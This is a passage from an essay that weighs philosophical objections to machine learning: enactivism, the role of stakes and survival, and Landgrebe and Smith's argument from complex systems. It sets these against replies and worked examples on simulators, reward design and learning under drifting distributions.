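Jiang and colleagues expect learning to level off here too, because the settings only vary a simulator that somebody designed for one kind of task. They would like to search among all the programs that could serve as environments. Their search would look for the program *m* with the highest value of

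C(m, π) + α Σ D(m, m_i) − Σ β_k G(m, m_k)

where C estimates how much the current policy π could learn from *m*, D is the distance between *m* and an environment m_i that the search has already found, and G is the distance between *m* and an example m_k of the tasks people care about. The weights α and β_k set the importance of each distance. Without the last term, the search would mostly find programs that don't run or that pose pointless puzzles. Jiang and colleagues present this as a goal for research and do not offer a system that achieves it.

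A critic can repeat the objection about the search itself, because it is also a program. Jiang and colleagues themselves point out that any collection of environments can be treated as a single universal one by numbering the environments and including the number in the state. Described that way, every simulator is static. But the physical universe is also static in this sense if its laws never change, and people still learn in it. An objection that applies to every possible learner cannot identify a particular weakness of machine learning. It is more useful to ask about specific gaps, such as whether the robot's training included stairs, or anything similar enough, before it encountered them.

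By the data processing inequality, making generated worlds more varied cannot add information about the real world that the generator's training data lacks. For example, a generator trained on last year's web pages has no information about a refund law passed this year. It might happen to simulate a shop that follows the new law, but a learner would have no basis for favoring that shop over the others.

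The system can learn about the new law only if somebody collects data from the world again. Jiang and colleagues describe how this could work for a virtual assistant that shops and makes bookings on the web. Developers would release the assistant, collect the cases it handled badly, add similar pages to the simulator and retrain it. They would then repeat the cycle, using the assistant's poor results in the simulation to decide which real data to collect next.

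Acting in the real world does not guarantee variety either. In another of their examples, the assistant finds good deals on Amazon, so it goes there more often, collects more of Amazon's pages, gets better at using them, and eventually visits no other shop. Another shop might save its user 12%, compared with Amazon's 8%, but if the assistant's only visit there happened to save 5%, it never returns to find out. Jiang and colleagues consider the stable points of performative prediction to be traps of this kind. The traffic app that always predicts 20 minutes is always right and learns nothing more about the road. To avoid such traps, a learner has to seek out situations it handles badly, whether simulated or real.

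### Does a learner need something to lose?

Even a perfectly varied simulator would not satisfy Pezzulo and colleagues, because they connect understanding with the interactions that keep an organism alive. Their paper is based on active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the paper's five authors, did most to develop. According to this theory, an animal whose sensations don't match its expectations can either revise the expectations or act to change the sensations. A lizard whose body "expects" to be at 35 degrees and senses 30 will move into the sun. The animal has to meet some of these expectations to survive.

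Enactivism, a related tradition in philosophy and cognitive science, treats perception as something an agent does. For example, a person feels the texture of a cloth by moving a finger across it. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) compare AI with four ideas from this tradition and find many shortcomings in reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field.

| Enactive idea | What reinforcement learning offers | What is missing |
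|---|---|---|
| Experience | The learner gathers its own data by acting | The skill and bodily involvement of an animal's experience |
| Inseparable action and perception | Action is central to learning, and some methods predict how actions change later observations | Most systems still perceive first and act afterwards |
| Autonomy | The learner judges its behaviour by the long-term results | Somebody else defines the reward |
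| Embodiment | Robots can learn through their own movements | Designers treat the body as a technical detail |

Rafiee and Sutton consider reinforcement learning more autonomous than older forms of control. A thermostat registers only how far the room's current temperature is from the target. A chess program that learns by reinforcement can come to value a sacrifice that looks bad at first but leads to checkmate ten moves later. Yet checkmate counts as success only because an engineer decided it does. Rafiee and Sutton argue that for an organism, success and failure come from the need to keep itself going. Some researchers reward a program for getting better at predicting its surroundings, which makes it less dependent on outside goals, but people still chose that rule.

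A critic could turn these ideas into a stronger argument than either paper makes:

1. To understand a situation, an agent has to grasp how it matters to the agent itself.
2. Things matter to an agent only if its continued existence depends on what it does.
3. A program's existence does not depend on what it does in training, and other people choose its rewards.
4. Programs therefore understand nothing, however much they interact.

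The best reply is to ask whether this argument concerns learning or meaning. If it concerns learning, programs with nothing to lose should be worse at some task. Imagine two identical robots that start with the same weights and move through identical rooms. When the first robot's battery runs out, its program subtracts 100 from the reward and somebody recharges it. The second robot's program also subtracts 100, but then somebody scraps the robot. Until that moment, both robots make the same updates, because the gradient depends on the reward, which is the same for both. The second robot has more to lose but learns nothing extra. Its stake would make a difference if engineers built new robots by copying the survivors, but that would be selection among robots, and each robot would still learn in the same way.

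The two-kitten experiment is good evidence that acting matters for perception. But both kittens had bodies and had to stay alive, so having a stake cannot explain the difference between them. The programs in the tandem experiment showed a similar difference without bodies or anything to lose. Together, these results suggest that a learner can benefit from acting whether or not it has a stake.

Rafiee and Sutton borrow an example from three other writers. A system that has watched many traffic lights can predict that yellow follows green and red follows yellow. If the light breaks, they say, the system has nothing else to rely on, while an enactive system could intervene and explore. They call this a difference of kind, not accuracy, but one can test it by putting a system in front of a broken light and watching what it does. Lampinen and colleagues' agents passed a comparable test without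 a body or a stake in the outcome, although they did have to act during it, as an enactivist would expect.

Rafiee and Sutton also write that large language models cannot evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. This seems too strong for models trained with verifiers. The small model that Zhang and colleagues studied on competition problems appeared to have learned when to stop and check its work, although it had no verifier to consult while writing. Its standard of correctness still came from outside, because a verifier had supplied the rewards in training.

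If the argument is instead about meaning, no performance could count against it, because a critic could still say that nothing mattered to a program that passed every test. The critic may be right, but then the argument is not about static data. A program might care about nothing even if every example it trained on depended on its own actions. An animal can also have its life at stake in surroundings that barely change, as a hamster in a bare cage does.

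Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that researchers need to make the enactive ideas more precise. They ask whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its learned skills, and whether a software agent with tools has a body. A coding agent that edits files and reads the resulting error messages meets a loose version of the embodiment requirement. They say that no existing method achieves autonomy in the strict sense, in which an agent's standards arise from its own organisation.

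### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith think that AI cannot achieve even the intelligence of an insect. In their book, they mainly argue that human-level AI would require a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system". The emulation would need a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour, and in their view no such model is possible for anything so complex. The second edition (2025) keeps this argument.

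Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, make a different argument, about the world in which a machine has to act. It bears more directly on training:

1. An intelligent agent has to cope with an open environment, as even ants do.
2. Complex systems, such as weather, animals and people, dominate open environments.
3. Complex systems keep acquiring new elements and new kinds of behaviour, so no sample of their past represents their future.
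4. Machine learning needs samples from a distribution that it can estimate reliably.
5. Machine learning therefore cannot produce an intelligent agent.

If this is correct, interaction does not help. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can supply suitable sequences of rewards for training on complex systems either. Their main example is a self-driving car in San Francisco or in the mountains around Lake Tahoe. A flock of birds might fly low across the road just as a child runs after a ball, or a confused pedestrian might stumble into the road in dense fog. They think such situations can always include something that the training data had no variable for.

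But a new kind of event does not necessarily require a new variable. A car's camera delivers the same number of pixels whether the road is empty or full of birds, so the network's inputs can represent scenes nobody anticipated. The pixel values follow a different distribution when the birds appear, and the network may respond badly. That is a serious practical problem, but it does not show that a model cannot be defined.

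Landgrebe and Smith also rely on the claim that complex systems are non-ergodic. Roughly, a process is ergodic if one long history gives the same averages as many separate histories. They write that nobody can deduce laws from observing a non-ergodic system, however long they observe it. A simple betting game is a counterexample. In each round, each player tosses a coin, and their money is multiplied by 1.5 for heads or 0.6 for tails. Averaged over many players, the money grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses 10% every two rounds, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The game is non-ergodic, but anyone who watches a few rounds can work out its rule. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need the stronger claim that the rules of complex systems also change in ways that no learner can follow.

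### What they say about GANs and reinforcement learning

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, discuss both methods. They say GANs work well for pictures because people can label pictures for the discriminator. They argue that a discriminator for conversation would have to separate meaningful remarks from meaningless ones, and that nobody could collect enough examples because the meaning of a remark depends on its context.

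This misdescribes the usual GAN, whose discriminator needs no human labels. Chi and colleagues trained language models against a discriminator that only had to distinguish the models' answers from GPT-5-Chat's, without a definition of what makes an answer meaningful.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that reinforcement learning works only for repeatable processes that end after a limited number of steps and that a machine can score automatically. Games qualify, and so does clearing debris, where the score can be the number of pieces removed. Conversation does not, because it has no winner. Microsoft built the chatbot XiaoIce to maximise the number of turns in a conversation, but Landgrebe and Smith doubt that the result would impress a person.

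They were right that the number of turns is a poor measure of a conversation. But reward models based on human preferences gave developers another way to score conversations. Although these scores are imperfect, chatbots trained partly on them now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2021 that a model trained on recorded conversations will fail "in some conversation in the near future", and in a way that people do not. That prediction is hard to refute because, however many conversations go well, a later one could still fail.

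In their early paper, Landgrebe and Smith concede that adversarial networks and reinforcement learning have let machines create new algorithms. They call these "notable exceptions" to the view that a computer cannot learn anything new, a view they trace to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. In their book, they also accept that DeepMind's Go program generated strategies that were absent from its examples, and they call self-play an excellent use of synthetic data. They deny only that such successes extend to language and other open settings.

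### Can a sum of rewards describe what an animal needs?

Landgrebe and Smith also object that reinforcement learning defines success as a sum of rewards collected step by step. They argue that no such sum could reproduce the pattern of rewards in the life of a fruit fly. They further complain that the standard definition describes the environment by a fixed variable, which cannot represent a predator following its prey from place to place.

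A fixed description can include things that move. The rules of chess never change, but they allow for an opponent who plays differently in every game. Similarly, T can give the probabilities of the prey's next movements, including its escape into another field.

Adding up rewards is a real limitation. Suppose a fly needs both sugar and water. One day it finds 5 units of each, and another day it finds 10 units of sugar and no water. At one point per unit, both days earn 10, although the second might kill the fly. A designer could instead score the whole day by whichever quantity is smaller, which gives 5 for the first day and 0 for the second. The derivation of the policy gradient still works, because it treats R(τ) as a single number for the whole trajectory and doesn't require that number to be a sum. Language models already learn from scores for a whole trajectory when a verifier judges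 a complete answer.

The designer still has to know that flies need water. Nobody can write down a score, as a sum or in any other form, that covers everything important in a person's life or a whole society. Landgrebe and Smith agree with Rafiee and Sutton that the standard of success comes from outside the machine.

### Rapaport's and Simon's replies

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes between "cannot" meaning that something is logically impossible and "cannot" meaning that nobody currently knows how to do it. Mathematicians have proved that it is logically impossible for a program to decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite this proof as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean. Rapaport, a computer scientist at the university where Smith teaches, argues that they show only that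 nobody currently knows how to model complex systems completely. They appeal to physicists who doubted that such models would ever exist, which is not a proof. Rapaport also quotes the complex systems textbook they rely on, which rejects the idea that these systems are incomprehensible.

Rapaport doubts that an intelligent machine needs a complete model. A balloonist who knew the position of every atom in the balloon would be no better at flying it, and would probably be distracted. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport thinks the cars should be judged against the number of serious accidents that human drivers have. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through San Francisco, one of the two places that Landgrebe and Smith chose as examples. Like human drivers, the taxis still have trouble with some unusual situations.

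In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) makes a similar point by asking whether people really cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. Forecasters' computer models of hurricanes are only approximate, but they are among the best tools anyone has. If using them counts as coping, a machine can cope with approximate models too. Otherwise, people cannot cope either, and the argument sets a standard for machines that no human meets.

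Simon also replies to the argument about copying the brain. Predicting exactly where a particular hurricane will reach land is much harder than building a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an exact copy of one person's mind might be impossible for the reasons Landgrebe and Smith give, but building human-level intelligence would not require one.

### Learning without a stable distribution

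Neither reply directly tests the premise that machine learning needs a distribution it can estimate reliably. Many standard theorems assume such a distribution, including some about fixed datasets, but some methods can follow a distribution that changes.

For example, a program predicts how long a bus journey will take. Traffic is getting worse, so the journey takes 0.1 minutes longer each day, with random variation of about 3 minutes either way. After 200 days, the average of all past journeys is about 10 minutes too low. A program that tracks the change instead corrects its prediction *m* after each journey *x*:

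m ← m + a(x − m)

If the journey lengthens by *d* minutes a day, the prediction settles at *d*/*a* minutes behind on average. With *a* = 0.1, that is 1 minute, and random variation typically adds an error of about 0.7 minutes. A larger *a* follows the change more closely but reacts more to random variation. The program never has a representative sample of future journeys, but the recent past is a good enough guide.

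Other methods make no assumption about a distribution at all. Suppose a program has to choose every day which of ten forecasters to trust. It gives each a weight, lowers the weight of those who turn out to be wrong, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. With suitable settings, its expected number of mistakes over T days exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most

√((T/2) ln 10)

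which is about 34 for 1,000 days. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chose to make the program fail. The premise that learning requires a stable distribution is therefore false as a general statement.

These guarantees are limited. If all ten forecasters are useless, the program will be too. If the bus company moves the route to another town, yesterday's journeys are little help in predicting today's. The bound also compares mistakes only on the outcomes that actually occurred, so it doesn't show how the world would have reacted to different choices. A more modest version of Landgrebe and Smith's argument survives, which is that no learner can cope with changes that are too fast or too unlike anything it can represent. That applies to people and ants as well, and only experiments can show how much change a given machine can follow.

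Rafiee and Sutton see the world almost as Landgrebe and Smith do. Both pairs hold that it exceeds anything an agent can represent, and both draw on the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that training cannot produce an intelligent machine, while Rafiee and Sutton conclude that a machine should never stop learning. The loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues studied shows that continual learning is hard to achieve, but not that it is impossible.

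### Is an AI system a product or a process?

Simon points out that a network in training has several features of the complex systems Landgrebe and Smith describe. Its weights change, the examples it samples can change, and it may never leave one region of its possible settings. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a finished model no longer learns. Whether these features count depends on whether "the system" means the trained model or the process of training it.

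Process philosophers such as Henri Bergson and Alfred North Whitehead held that processes are more fundamental to reality than things are. Someone who applies this view to AI would see a released model as one stage in a larger process that includes data collection, training, use and people's reactions. This description is reasonable, but it does not by itself answer the charge, because training the photograph sorter is also a process, even though its folder of pictures stays the same throughout.

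The distinction is more useful when a company keeps retraining, as Cursor does with Composer. Landgrebe and Smith's description of trained models as deterministic fits each version of Composer, but not the whole cycle of release and retraining, which includes programmers who change how they work and engineers who change the reward.
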